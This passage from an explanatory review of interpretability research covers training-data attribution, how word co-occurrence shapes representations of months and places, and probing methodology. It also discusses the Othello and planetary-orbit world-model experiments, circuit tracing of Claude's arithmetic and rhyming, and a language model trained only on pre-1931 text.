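The direct examples were no less important when models were trained on more text. For words like "anymore", removing the examples lowered accuracy by 16 percentage points in a model trained on 68 million tokens and by 32 points in one trained on 5.6 billion. Accuracy without the examples rose from 18 to 54 per cent, but chance is 50 per cent, so the model trained on more text may have lost a preference for the wrong sentences without learning the rule.

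Together, the results suggest that models can learn a rare pattern from common, related patterns if the words are familiar. They give little reason to expect the same for a new word or for a pattern that depends on a few special words.

### Tracing a concept instead of an output

Many of the influential passages that Grosse and colleagues found for small models shared only a word or two with the output. This is partly because influence functions usually estimate a document's effect on the loss for one particular output. A document can therefore score highly by making that output's exact words more probable, even if researchers are studying a broader trait such as flattery.

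*Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) starts from a concept inside the model. A linear probe can identify a direction, a list of numbers *v*, that corresponds to the concept. Multiplying *v* by the model's activations *a*, entry by entry, and adding the products measures how strongly the concept is present. For example, if *v* is (0.6, 0.8) and *a* is (2, 1), the result is 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2. Concept Influence estimates how this number would change if a training example had slightly more weight, and keeps the rest of the influence formula the same.

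To test Concept Influence, Kowal and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on four datasets in which half the examples were flawed, containing bad medical advice or insecure code, for instance. They then removed the highest-scoring examples and retrained the model. On all four datasets, selecting the examples with Concept Influence reduced a measure of malicious behaviour more than selecting them with ordinary influence functions did.

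The paper also tests a shortcut that skips the gradients and measures only how strongly the concept is present when the model processes each training example. This took 57 seconds for 1,000 examples, compared with 1,170 seconds for Concept Influence, and in many cases worked about as well as ordinary influence functions. But it can give a high score to an example the model would have produced anyway, and training on such an example changes the model little.

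Concept Influence can show which examples strengthen a direction that researchers have already chosen, but not that they chose the right one. If a probe for malice actually detects rude language, the method will find rude examples and may miss polite but harmful ones. These tests also cover only fine-tuning, so they don't identify which pretraining documents gave the model the concept. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) comes closer to doing so by tracing circuits inside a model to training examples, then changing the data to check whether those examples affect how the circuits form.

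## How word co-occurrence shapes internal representations

Counts of which words appear near each other predict much of the structure in a language model's representations of months, years and cities. The activations for the names of the twelve months lie around a circle in calendar order, and those for years lie along a curve. A linear probe can recover a city's latitude and longitude from the activations for its name.

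### From pairs of words to positions

Raw co-occurrence counts mostly reflect how common each word is, since "the" appears near everything. Pointwise mutual information, or PMI, corrects for this:

PMI(*i*, *j*) = log [P(*i*, *j*) / (P(*i*) P(*j*))]

P(*i*, *j*) is the probability of finding the words *i* and *j* near each other, and P(*i*) P(*j*) is what that probability would be if the words were unrelated. Suppose "ski" appears in 20 of 1,000 passages and "December" in 50. They would share one passage by chance. If they share four, the ratio is 4 and the PMI is log 4, or about 1.39. Unrelated words have a PMI of zero, and words that tend to appear in different places have a negative PMI. *Word Embedding Algorithms as Generalized Low Rank Models and their Canonical Form* (2019) suggests "politics" and "cereal" as a likely example of a pair with negative PMI.

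Word embeddings are vectors that represent words, often with a few hundred entries each. The program word2vec learns them by predicting which words appear near each other. Omer Levy and Yoav Goldberg proved in 2014 that word2vec in effect factors the table of PMI values, shifted by a constant, which means it finds vectors whose entry-by-entry products add up to the values in the shifted table. The proof assumes that each vector has at least as many entries as the vocabulary has words (*InfiniteWalk*, 2020). Real embeddings are far shorter, so they can keep only the strongest patterns in the table.

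Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, use a close relative of PMI:

M(*i*, *j*) = [P(*i*, *j*) − P(*i*) P(*j*)] / ½[P(*i*, *j*) + P(*i*) P(*j*)]

For "ski" and "December", M is (4 − 1) / 2.5 = 1.2. M always lies between −2 and 2, whereas PMI is minus infinity for any pair that never co-occurs.

### Four seasons on a ring

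The theory assumes a symmetry in the text: how strongly two months co-occur depends only on the interval between them. January and February should then have the same M as November and December. The four seasons are enough to show what follows. Suppose a season's name appears near itself 4 times as often as chance predicts, near an adjacent season 1.22 times as often, and near the opposite season 0.67 times as often. The values of M are then:

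| | Winter | Spring | Summer | Autumn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winter | 1.2 | 0.2 | −0.4 | 0.2 |
| Spring | 0.2 | 1.2 | 0.2 | −0.4 |
| Summer | −0.4 | 0.2 | 1.2 | 0.2 |
| Autumn | 0.2 | −0.4 | 0.2 | 1.2 |

Each row is the one above it moved one place to the right, with the last entry wrapping round to the front.

The strongest patterns in such a table are its eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues. An eigenvector is a list of numbers that the table, when multiplied by it, returns unchanged except for a constant factor, the eigenvalue. Take (1, 0, −1, 0). Its product with the winter row is 1.2 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 + (−0.4) × (−1) + 0.2 × 0 = 1.6. The other three rows give 0, −1.6 and 0, so the result is the original list times 1.6. The table has four eigenvectors:

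| Eigenvector | Eigenvalue | Pattern |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, −1, 0) | 1.6 | Winter against summer |
| (0, 1, 0, −1) | 1.6 | Spring against autumn |
| (1, 1, 1, 1) | 1.2 | The same for every season |
| (1, −1, 1, −1) | 0.4 | Alternating |

The pattern that is the same for every season can't tell them apart, and subtracting the average vector removes it. To turn the others into coordinates, scale each one to length 1 and multiply it by the square root of its eigenvalue:

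| | First coordinate | Second coordinate | Third coordinate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winter | 0.89 | 0 | 0.32 |
| Spring | 0 | 0.89 | −0.32 |
| Summer | −0.89 | 0 | 0.32 |
| Autumn | 0 | −0.89 | −0.32 |

The seasons lie in order on a circle of radius 0.89 in the first two coordinates, each a quarter turn from the next. The third coordinate raises winter and summer and lowers spring and autumn, which bends the circle into the shape of a Pringle crisp. The same calculation for the twelve months puts neighbouring months 30 degrees apart.

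The symmetry guarantees only that the coordinates are waves around the ring. The slowest wave, which goes round once a year, dominates because neighbouring seasons co-occur more than opposite ones. If we swapped the table's values for neighbouring seasons (0.2) and opposite seasons (−0.4), the alternating pattern would have the largest eigenvalue, 2.2, and the main division would separate winter and summer from spring and autumn.

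Years have a beginning and an end, so the slowest waves trace an open curve, and faster ones add ripples to it. Places vary in two dimensions, and the slowest waves rise gradually from one side of the map to the other. A linear probe computes a weighted sum, so it can approximate latitude or longitude by combining a few of these waves.

### The same shapes in a language model

Karkada and colleagues counted pairs of words up to 16 words apart in 2.7 billion words of English Wikipedia and found the expected pattern for months and years. They then gave Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google, prompts such as "The month of the year is January" and plotted its activations. The months formed a circle, and the years from 1700 to 2020 formed a rippled curve. Both shapes were much like those calculated from the Wikipedia counts. For 48 US states, the main patterns in Gemma's activations resembled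 those of a model in which co-occurrence depends only on the distance between states. These results are mostly comparisons of plots, so they show a strong likeness but don't measure how much of Gemma's representation the theory explains.

Storan, Tolias and Miolane (2026), in *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry*, tested the symmetry itself on a much smaller Wikipedia sample of 17 million words. A co-occurrence table that depended only on the interval between months explained 87 per cent of the variation in the real table. They extended the theory to other symmetries and derived the circle of fifths, a standard diagram in music theory, from the order of chords in Bach's chorales. They caution that many families of words have no such symmetry.

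Some of the exceptions also fit the theory. The curve for years has kinks at the two world wars because so many articles discuss those years. "May" lies off the circle of months in word embeddings because it is also a verb. In Gemma, when the prompt makes the meaning clear, "May" moves back towards the circle over successive layers, which a fixed vector for each word can't do. Gemma also represents 1735, 1835 and 1935 similarly because it processes years one digit at a time, which is unrelated to co-occurrence.

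The choice of text can matter more than the amount. Some language models place stars and constellations on a sphere that matches the sky. Storan and colleagues found almost no relation between co-occurrence and position in the sky in their Wikipedia sample, where the names usually refer to other things. Co-occurrence in four old stargazing guides, with less than a hundredth as much text, produced a rough version of the sphere. The team had chosen these guides from 24 astronomy books because their co-occurrence tracked positions in the sky, so some agreement was expected.

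### How much of the map is in the word vectors

Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark reported in 2024 that linear probes could read places and dates from Llama-2 models, and they took this as evidence that the models learn more than superficial statistics. In *World Properties without World Models*, Barenholtz (2026) ran the same kind of probe on word embeddings, using Gurnee and Tegmark's lists of places and historical figures. The table gives the share of variance each probe explained on names it was not trained on.

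| Source of the vectors | Latitude | Longitude | Year of death |
|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe, averaged over the words in a name | 48% | 55% | 54% |
| Wikipedia2Vec, one vector per Wikipedia article | 79% | 79% | 80% |
| Pythia, 2.8 billion parameters | 77% | 81% | 74% |
| Llama-2, 7 billion parameters | 89% | 90% | 82% |

GloVe and Wikipedia2Vec are fixed embeddings that do no computation on the name. Wikipedia2Vec has an advantage because each vector already belongs to the right person or place, while a language model must infer which one a name refers to. Even so, associations between words and articles were enough to match Pythia on places and come close to Llama-2 on dates.

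The words that tracked longitude included British spellings such as "organising", which were closer to the vectors of eastern places, and the names of American universities, such as "ucla" and "purdue", which were closer to those of western places. Such clues are good for sorting places into countries, and knowing only the country would explain about 96 per cent of the variance in this test, so high scores are little evidence of finer detail. Llama-2 did represent location much more precisely than Wikipedia2Vec, with a typical error of 758 kilometres compared with 2,448. But when Barenholtz left a whole continent out of the probe's training, none of the representations located its places better than guessing their average position would have.

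### Removing every direct link between months

Karkada and colleagues tested whether the circle of months depends on sentences that name two months together. To remove the information in those Wikipedia sentences, they set the co-occurrence of every pair of months to the level expected by chance, then computed embeddings with 1,000 entries from the altered table. The months (excluding "May") still formed a circle in the right order, and the products of their vectors closely matched the erased values.

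The seasons show where the missing information comes from. Erase the whole table of seasons above, but keep the values of M between each season and four other words:

| | snow | blossom | beach | harvest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winter | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Spring | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Summer | −1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Autumn | 0 | −1 | 0 | 1 |

The product of the winter row with itself is 2, its product with the spring or autumn row is 0, and its product with the summer row is −2. Neighbouring seasons are again closer than opposite ones, and the seasons again form a ring, even though no season's name ever appears near another.

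The same is true of the real months. Ten strongly seasonal words were enough to restore their order, but the number words from "one" to "seventeen" were not, because their use doesn't vary with the season. The months' co-occurrences with each other take up only 144 of the 625 million entries in the full table. Thousands of other words, such as "ski" and "hurricane", also vary in use with the season, and the pattern they share is so strong that erasing those 144 entries barely changes it.

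The circle survives the removal of sentences that name both January and February because it comes from counts of word pairs spread over the whole vocabulary. This may also partly explain why OLMo 2 kept much of its accuracy on facts when researchers replaced only the documents that named both entities. Removing direct mentions tests only whether a model depends on those mentions, so neither result shows that a model has gone beyond co-occurrence statistics.

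Karkada and colleagues edited a table rather than retraining a language model, so their result is proven only for word embeddings. In an earlier study of word embeddings, Hsiao-Yu Chiang and colleagues instead removed sentences from the training text. Analogies such as "king" to "queen" as "man" to "woman" still held after they removed every sentence that contained a pair of the words involved. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, found clusters of related words and circular structures in small networks that compress bag-of-words data.

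### Retraining on scrambled numbers

In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained transformers with 300 million parameters on 10 billion tokens of web text in which they had changed the numbers in different ways. They then tested whether a linear probe could use the embedding of each number from 0 to 999 to identify its last digit. They scored the probe's accuracy on a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect.

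| Training text | Score for the last digit |
|---|---|
| Original | 85.4 |
| No more than one number in each training sequence | 45.0 |
| Numbers swapped between passages, with their order kept | 28.8 |
| Every number replaced by a random one, with the same overall frequencies | About 0 |

Number frequencies alone therefore did not help the models learn a number's last digit. The models learned it from the surrounding words and from other numbers nearby, and they learned it less well from either source alone.

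The effect of the same text varied with the model's design. An LSTM, an older kind of recurrent network, scored about 0 on the original text, although its embeddings contained an even stronger pattern that repeated every ten numbers. The frequencies of numbers in the corpus also contain that pattern. A researcher who looked only for the pattern would have wrongly concluded that the LSTM had learned about last digits, when it had only learned which numbers are common.

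### How often a pair must appear

Facts can also have a simple geometry. For some relations, such as a country and its capital, one linear formula approximates how a model gets from the subject to the answer:

*o* ≈ W*s* + *b*

In the formula *o* ≈ W*s* + *b*, *s* is the model's internal vector for the subject, such as France, and *o* is the vector from which it predicts the answer, Paris. W, a table of numbers, and *b*, a vector, are the same for every country. Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, fitted such formulas for about two dozen relations, using eight examples for each. To test a formula, they used it to edit the subject's vector and checked whether the model's answer changed as intended, for example from trumpet to guitar as the instrument Miles Davis played.

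The success of these edits had a correlation of 0.82 with the average number of times a relation's subjects and answers appeared together in training. The correlation with the subject's own frequency was 0.66. Above a certain average count, the edits consistently worked more than 90 per cent of the time:

| Model | Average co-occurrences needed |
|---|---|
| OLMo, 7 billion parameters | About 1,000 |
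| GPT-J, 6 billion parameters | About 2,000 |
| OLMo, 1 billion parameters | About 4,000 |

It made no difference whether an OLMo model reached that count early or late in training. Some relations became linear at lower counts, so reaching it is sufficient in these models but not strictly necessary. A model can also recall facts that don't fit a linear formula. When given a few examples, the larger OLMo model named the right constellation for 84 per cent of stars, but the edits worked for only 44 per cent. Stars and their constellations had appeared together about 21 times on average.

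Merullo and colleagues also used how well the linear formulas worked to estimate how often a term appeared in the training data. They fitted the method to OLMo and applied it to GPT-J. The estimates for answers were within a factor of ten of the true count 65 per cent of the time, compared with 31 per cent for always guessing the average. Estimates for pairs of terms were little or no better than that baseline in most tests.

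Individual estimates could be far off. The method estimated 3.0 million occurrences of "Australia", close to the true 3.6 million, but 974,550 of the constellation Boötes, which actually appeared 2,817 times. "Princess Diana" appeared 27,094 times, but the estimate was 5,826 when the subject was Prince William and 131 when it was Prince Harry. The method can tell very common terms from rare ones in a secret corpus, but it can't recover a term's count.

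A newer study, *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation* (Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues, 2026), found a weaker link. It tested 28 relations in OLMo 3 7B and measured how often the formula gave the same answer as the model. The correlation between this agreement and co-occurrence was only 0.46. Part of the difference from earlier work may come from the measure, which checks only the first token of an answer. When the model was asked where people had studied, its answer began with "University" for 54 of 91 people, and a formula can match that token without any information about the person.

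A better predictor, with a correlation of 0.74, was how prominent the answer already was in the model's representation of the subject when the prompt said only that the subject "is known for" something. For example, a country readily brings its capital to mind, but few people are known for who their father is. Frequent co-occurrence may be one reason an answer becomes prominent, so the two explanations are compatible. But linearity seems to help predict generalisation in a way that frequency doesn't. *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It* (2026) reports that, across eleven models and 70 relations, models generalised new knowledge better when the relation it was built on was more linear before fine-tuning, even after controlling for how frequent the subjects were.

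### A circle that the model does not turn

Even a perfect account of where the months lie in a model's internal representations would not show how the model uses their positions. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B answers "what month is six months after August?" by adding 6 and 8 to get 14, as in any other sum, and then converting 14 into February. It does this even though it represents the months on a circle, where the answer is half a turn from August.

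The team showed this by copying activations from one prompt to another. When they copied the result of "6+8=" into a question about months, the model usually answered "February". When they copied from the month question into a sum, it usually answered 14, or sometimes 114. A group of 28 neurons in one layer helps with the addition, whether the question is about months, weekdays, hours or plain numbers. The model represents the answer on a circle only several layers later.

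This also explains some of the model's mistakes. Llama often fails on questions like "what month is twenty months after October?", where the count runs past the end of the year. In 63 per cent of the tests on month questions that Llama had answered wrongly, the copied activations still produced the correct sum (10 + 20 = 30 in this example). In those cases, the model had added correctly but failed to convert the total into a month.

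## What probing shows about internal models of the world

A model may represent something without using it in the expected way, as the circle of months in Llama-3.1-8B illustrates. The same problem arises in testing whether a model has learned the rules of a game or the laws of motion. Even a successful probe can be misleading about what the activations contain.

### What a successful probe proves

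Researchers train a probe on a model's activations for many inputs, each labelled with the property they are studying, then test it on new inputs.

A probe can score well by learning the task itself, even if the model has learned nothing about it. For example, if the activations only identify each word, a powerful part-of-speech probe can memorise that "dog" is usually a noun. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed training the same probe on a second, meaningless task. They gave each word one of 45 tags at random, so "dog" might always count as an adverb. A probe can learn these tags only by memorising words. They called the gap between the probe's accuracy on the real tags and on the random ones its selectivity.

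| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 points |
| Small neural network | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 points |

The two probes did equally well on the real tags, but the neural network probe could memorise almost any labels, so its success is much weaker evidence about ELMo, the 2018 language model being probed.

Another danger is that the input gives the answer away. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, compares each probe with a floor, which is the score a simple program can reach using only surface features of the input, such as its letters and words. The share of the remaining room that the probe recovers is

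U = (probe score − floor) / (ceiling − floor),

where the ceiling is the best possible score. With a floor of 0.80 and a ceiling of 1, a probe that scores 0.95 recovers 75 per cent of the room, and one that scores 0.80 recovers none. Garg rechecked several well-known results in this way:

| What the probe reads | Floor | Probe |
|---|---|---|
| A user's age, gender, education or social status | 92 to 98% | 94 to 98% |
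| Locations in New York City (variance explained) | 33% | 22 to 36% |
| Whether a translation is correct, after training only on comparisons of numbers | 49% | 97% |

The first two results show little, because the conversations were written to reveal the user's traits and many New York place names include a borough. The third is good evidence of abstraction. The wording of a statement about which number is larger doesn't help to judge whether a Spanish translation is correct, so the probe must have found something that true statements on both subjects share.

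For places around the world, the published probes achieved 63 to 77 per cent of the possible improvement over a baseline that used only the letters in each name. But that baseline left out the associations between words, which Barenholtz found contain much of the geographic information.

To test whether a model uses the information a probe finds, researchers change the model's activations until the probe gives a different reading. If the model's output changes to match, the information affects what the model does.

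### A board the model never saw

The best-known experiment of this kind used the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on a 64-square board. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's discs, and the trapped discs change colour. One move can flip discs in several directions, and a disc can change colour many times in a game.

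Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a transformer, Othello-GPT, on 20 million Othello games of random legal moves. Each game was a list of squares, such as "C5, C6, D6", with no board, colours or rules. On new games, the model's top prediction was illegal 0.01 per cent of the time, compared with 93 per cent for an untrained model. Another copy, trained without any games that opened on C5, one of the four possible first moves, had an error rate of 0.02 per cent.

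The team then trained probes to predict from the model's activations whether each square was black, white or empty. A probe that was a small neural network misclassified only 1.7 per cent of squares in the best layer. The same kind of probe misclassified more than 25 per cent using the activations of an untrained model, so the probe had not learned the rules of Othello by itself.

Linear probes did badly, with error rates above 20 per cent. That result means little, because Garg's baseline, a program that knows who placed each disc but ignores all the flips, gets 80 per cent of squares right.

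The linear probes had been trained on the wrong labels. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) replaced "black" and "white" with "mine" and "yours", where "mine" means belonging to the player about to move. In Garg's comparison, a linear probe for these labels scores 99 per cent, against a floor of 81 per cent. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) explains why these labels suit the model better. Othello-GPT predicts moves for black and white in turn, and whether a move is legal depends only on which discs belong to the player making it.

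Li and colleagues' intervention had four steps:

1. Give the model part of a game and choose one disc.
2. In a middle layer, adjust the activations until the probe reports the other colour for that disc.
3. Do the same in each later layer, because information from before the edit would otherwise partly undo it.
4. Compare the model's predicted moves with the legal moves on the edited board.

After the edit, the predictions averaged 0.12 errors per position, counting both illegal moves and missed legal ones, compared with 2.68 without the edit. The edits worked just as well on boards that no legal game can produce, with 0.06 errors instead of 2.59.

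### Why counting moves is not enough

Suppose a row in Othello contains a black disc, then a white disc, then an empty square. Black can play on the empty square and trap the white disc. But if a black move in another row has already flipped that disc, this row no longer makes the move legal, even though nobody has played in it since. The flip may have happened thirty moves ago, so a table of what usually follows the last few moves won't reflect it.

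A table of whole games doesn't work either. If each turn offered only five legal moves, there would be 5¹², or about 244 million, ways to play the first twelve moves, and most of them would never occur in 20 million training games. No sequence of legal moves leads to the impossible boards in the editing experiment, so the table would have no counts for them.

Othello-GPT is still trained to minimise the usual pretraining loss. In random games, every legal move is equally likely, so the ideal probabilities depend only on the state of the board. Like the class of animal words in the five-sentence corpus, the board state is a category with no label in the training data, and a model that learns it can make good predictions for sequences that were not in that data.

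Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, later found that seven language models trained on Othello, including Llama-2 and Qwen2.5, all learned the layout of the board. In *MetaOthello* (2026), models trained on several versions of the rules at once represented the board for each version.

A model also represents squares that don't affect the next move, presumably because they will matter later. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) trained a "myopic" model, whose computation at each position is optimised only for the next prediction. This model represented the board much less accurately than an ordinary model, but it also predicted moves less well.

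### A board built from local rules

Finding a representation of the board inside the model doesn't explain how the model computes it. *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* (2024), a post on the forum LessWrong, suggests that the model uses many rules of thumb, each covering a small part of the board. For example, when the opponent plays on A4 and the next two squares in line, B4 and C4, are occupied, the model shifts its representation of B4, C4 and D4 towards "yours". This is often right, because the move may have flipped discs along that line, but when it is wrong, later layers have to correct it.

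Other neurons detect the arrangements of discs that make a move legal. There are 1,036 of these arrangements, and neurons in three of the eight layers identified 75 per cent of them almost perfectly. Others respond mainly to the number of moves played so far. This number helps predict which moves are legal because corner squares are rarely legal early in a game, and using it this way is close to using a simple frequency statistic.

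Readers of the post disagreed about whether such rules count as an algorithm. One pointed out that an ordinary program for finding legal moves also runs a long series of local checks, which would look unrelated if they ran at once. Another noted that updating the board one move at a time can take 60 steps, while the model has only eight layers. This is a strong reply for Othello, because a network with so few layers may have to use many parallel rules, and the editing experiment shows that the rules produce a board that the model then uses.

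In some models, though, the board that a probe reads seems to have only a weak effect on the choice of move. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) searched for move sequences that would lead such models to predict illegal moves. Choosing sequences to mislead the board probe was not an effective way to find them. Training a model to represent the board more accurately also did almost nothing to prevent illegal predictions.

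### Predicting orbits without the law of gravitation

A coherent model of the world should also help with new tasks. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* by giving trained models a little data about a new task and examining how they generalised from it. They call this an inductive bias probe. An inductive bias is a tendency to prefer some generalisations over others.

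Their main example was planetary motion. They trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on the positions of planets in 10 million simulated solar systems. It predicted new orbits almost perfectly, explaining more than 99.99 per cent of the variance. They then trained it further to predict the gravitational force on each planet. By Newton's law, the force is proportional to

*m*₁*m*₂ / *r*²,

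where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the masses of the planet and its sun and *r* is the distance between them.

The model's force predictions were poor. A program that searches for a formula to fit a set of numbers found a different formula for the predictions in each of five samples of solar systems. In one formula, the force was proportional to cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)), which doesn't depend on distance. The task was possible, because the same program found Newton's law every time when it was given the predictions of a simple method that had access to the true masses and positions.

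The team also tested three reasoning models from 2025: o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each received 450 positions from a solar system, with the force given for ten of them, and had to predict the force for the rest. Most of the results were poor, although Newton's law presumably appeared many times in the models' training data. This is weaker evidence, because the prompt didn't identify the numbers as forces and the test covered only five solar systems.

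For Othello, the team made up tasks that give each board a random label of 0 or 1. A model that generalises from the board should give the same label to two move sequences that lead to the same board, and often give different labels to sequences that lead to different boards. On a scale where 1 is perfect, a transformer trained on Othello scored 0.70 for same-board sequences and 0.62 for different-board sequences. An untrained transformer scored 0.71 and 0.84. The trained model was especially likely to treat different boards alike when they had the same legal next moves, so it seems to generalise from the legal moves more than from the whole board.

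But the same paper has evidence that the trained model had learned a lot about the board. When the team trained both transformers to report which colour had more discs, the one already trained on Othello reached 95.6 per cent accuracy and the other 75.4. Knowing only the legal moves would not be enough for this task. The model had the information but didn't rely on it by default when it had only a few examples.

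*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) argues that the orbit model failed partly because of how positions were encoded. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 tokens, and the model started training with no information that neighbouring tokens stood for neighbouring places. Even after training, a linear probe on the token vectors explained only 86 per cent of the variance in position, and a model without an accurate map can't compute distances.

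Liu and colleagues instead gave small transformers the coordinates as ordinary numbers, with some noise added in training to make them more robust. What the models learned then depended on how many past positions they could see:

| Positions visible | Variance explained, gravitational force | Variance explained, shape of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 99.9% | About 90% |
| 100 | About 90% | 99.8% |

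A model given a long history of positions could fit an ellipse to the orbit and continue it, as Johannes Kepler did before Newton explained the motion with forces. A model given only two positions represented the force much more precisely. The long-history model made better predictions, so accurate prediction doesn't necessarily favour the deeper law. Linear probes don't show whether the two-position model would apply its representation of force to a new task, which was the original question.

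### Concepts and plans in a larger model

Models of games and orbits are small and specialised. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model that Anthropic released in 2024. They built a replacement model that imitates it with 30 million features, each active on relatively few inputs and often easy to interpret. They then used circuit tracing to find which features influenced which others, and tested the results by changing the corresponding activations in Claude itself.

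Claude completed "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". Word counts might explain this, since texts about Texas often mention both cities. The tracing suggested that Claude also used an intermediate step, with features for Dallas activating features for Texas. When the team replaced the Texas features with California features, the answer changed to "Sacramento". A more direct association between Dallas and Austin was also active, so both stored patterns and step-by-step reasoning contributed to the answer.

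When asked for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese, Claude used largely the same features for smallness and for finding an opposite. Shared concepts don't guarantee that a fact learned in one language will be available in another, as experiments with English and Persian showed in a much smaller model.

Claude also chose rhymes in advance. After a line of verse ending in "grab it", features for "rabbit" and "habit" became active before Claude had written any of the next line, which ended in "rabbit". The team could change the probabilities for the last word by suppressing these features and activating one for "green", but only at the line break. An n-gram model can't plan ahead like this. The team found signs of such planning in about half the poems they examined.

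These are selected successes. The method gave a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts the team tried, and even then captured only a small part of what the model was doing. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues found similar evidence of planning in Leela Chess Zero, a chess program rather than a language model (*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*). They found that it represents its best future moves and relies on them in some positions.

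### Adding 36 and 59

The tracing of Claude's arithmetic found two paths that work in parallel, one approximate and one exact. For 36 + 59, they combine roughly as follows:

1. Some features represent the approximate size of each number, and others its last digit.
2. The approximate path estimates that the sum is somewhere near 92.
3. The exact path combines a last digit of 6 with a last digit of 9, which gives a sum ending in 5.
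4. Later features combine the two results and favour 95.

With invented scores, the last step might look like this:

| Possible answer | Score for being near 92 | Score for ending in 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 92 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| 95 | 2.5 | 3 | 5.5 |
| 105 | 0 | 3 | 3 |

Neither path is enough by itself, but together they favour the right answer. The scores act as logarithms of probabilities, so 95, with a score 1.5 higher, is about 4.5 times as probable as 85.

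Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, had found something similar, which they call a "bag of heuristics", in four open models, including Llama 3 8B. In Llama, about 200 neurons in each later layer were enough for most correct answers to a given type of problem, such as addition. Of these neurons, 91 per cent followed a pattern the team could describe. For 226 − 68, for example, one neuron responded because the result lies between 150 and 180, and it made every number in that range more probable. Others responded to features such as an even first number. Together, many small increases made 158 the most probable answer.

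To test this, the team switched off all the neurons that followed one pattern. Accuracy fell by an average of 29 points, from 95 per cent, on problems that fitted the pattern, and by less on other problems. It didn't drop to zero because several other patterns still supported the right answer.

The two studies differ mainly in emphasis. Claude's approximate path has much the same function as Llama's neurons for ranges of results, and its exact path relies on a memorised fact about last digits. But that fact applies to all 81 sums of a two-digit number ending in 6 and one ending in 9, however often each sum appears in the corpus. A model can also use such rules across different subjects, as with the addition neurons that Feucht and colleagues found.

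Learned rules of this kind are much more powerful than corpus counts because they give answers for inputs that never occurred in training. They can still fall short of a general method. Column addition never fails when done correctly, but Llama gets some sums wrong. Nikankin and colleagues found that these errors occurred because the rules that applied gave the correct number too little support, not because Llama lacked relevant rules.

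Researchers therefore have to test case by case how close a set of rules comes to a coherent world model. Othello-GPT's rules produce a board that researchers can edit with predictable results, while the orbit model's force predictions followed no consistent law. The arithmetic results may also depend on how a model tokenizes numbers. Llama 3 8B represents every number up to 1,000 as a single token, so its input lacks the separate digits that column addition needs. Nikankin and colleagues note that a model with one token per digit might learn a different method.

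## Tasks and answers absent from the training data

Llama's rules for addition work on sums that its corpus may never have contained, but that corpus was full of other sums. Testing the strongest version of the corpus-frequency picture, that a model can do only what its training text contains, requires an idea or skill that is missing from the corpus altogether. Researchers can rarely be sure that something is missing from a modern web corpus, so some train models only on old text. Asking a current model to pretend that it is 1930 is no substitute, because such prompts don't reliably remove later knowledge (Varnum et al., 2026, *Time Machine Experiments*).

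### A model that stops at 1930

Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026, *Introducing talkie*) trained Talkie-1930, a model with 13 billion parameters, on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931. The training text includes books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and court decisions.

Felin and Holweg imagined a language model trained on everything written up to 1633, and some of Talkie's output is what they would expect from such a model. The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks* reports that, when asked about the world in 2026, Talkie described a Europe crossed by iron railways, with steamships linking London and New York in ten days. It also called a second world war unlikely. The fastest liners were crossing the Atlantic in about five days by 1929, so the ten-day crossing was out of date even for 1930, possibly because much of Talkie's training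 data is far older.

Levine and colleagues also measured how surprising nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events were to Talkie. Surprise rose for events after 1930, most clearly for those of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off. The rise confirms that the cutoff had an effect, but it is weak evidence about Talkie's ability to predict later events, because descriptions of those events also use newer words.

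A test with computer programming is more informative, because nobody had written a program for a digital computer by 1930. The team showed old-text models of several sizes some example Python functions, then asked them to write new ones to solve problems from HumanEval, a standard set of programming problems. Each model had 100 attempts at each problem. The old-text models solved far fewer problems than models of the same design trained on web text, which includes code, but the old-text models' scores rose slowly with size.

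All the correct programs were either a single simple line or a small change to one of the examples. In the best case, the prompt contained an encoder for a shift cipher, and the model wrote the decoder by copying the encoder and changing a plus sign to a minus sign. Levine and colleagues think this suggests an understanding of inverse functions, but copying with occasional small changes would also sometimes produce the decoder in 100 attempts. It would help to know how often the model made this change rather than a useless one.

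Sloan (2026), in *Talkie and Claude (no, the other one)*, writes that a clever person from the 1930s could learn Python without difficulty and that Talkie can't really do so. But that person would get months of practice, while Talkie got a few examples in a prompt.

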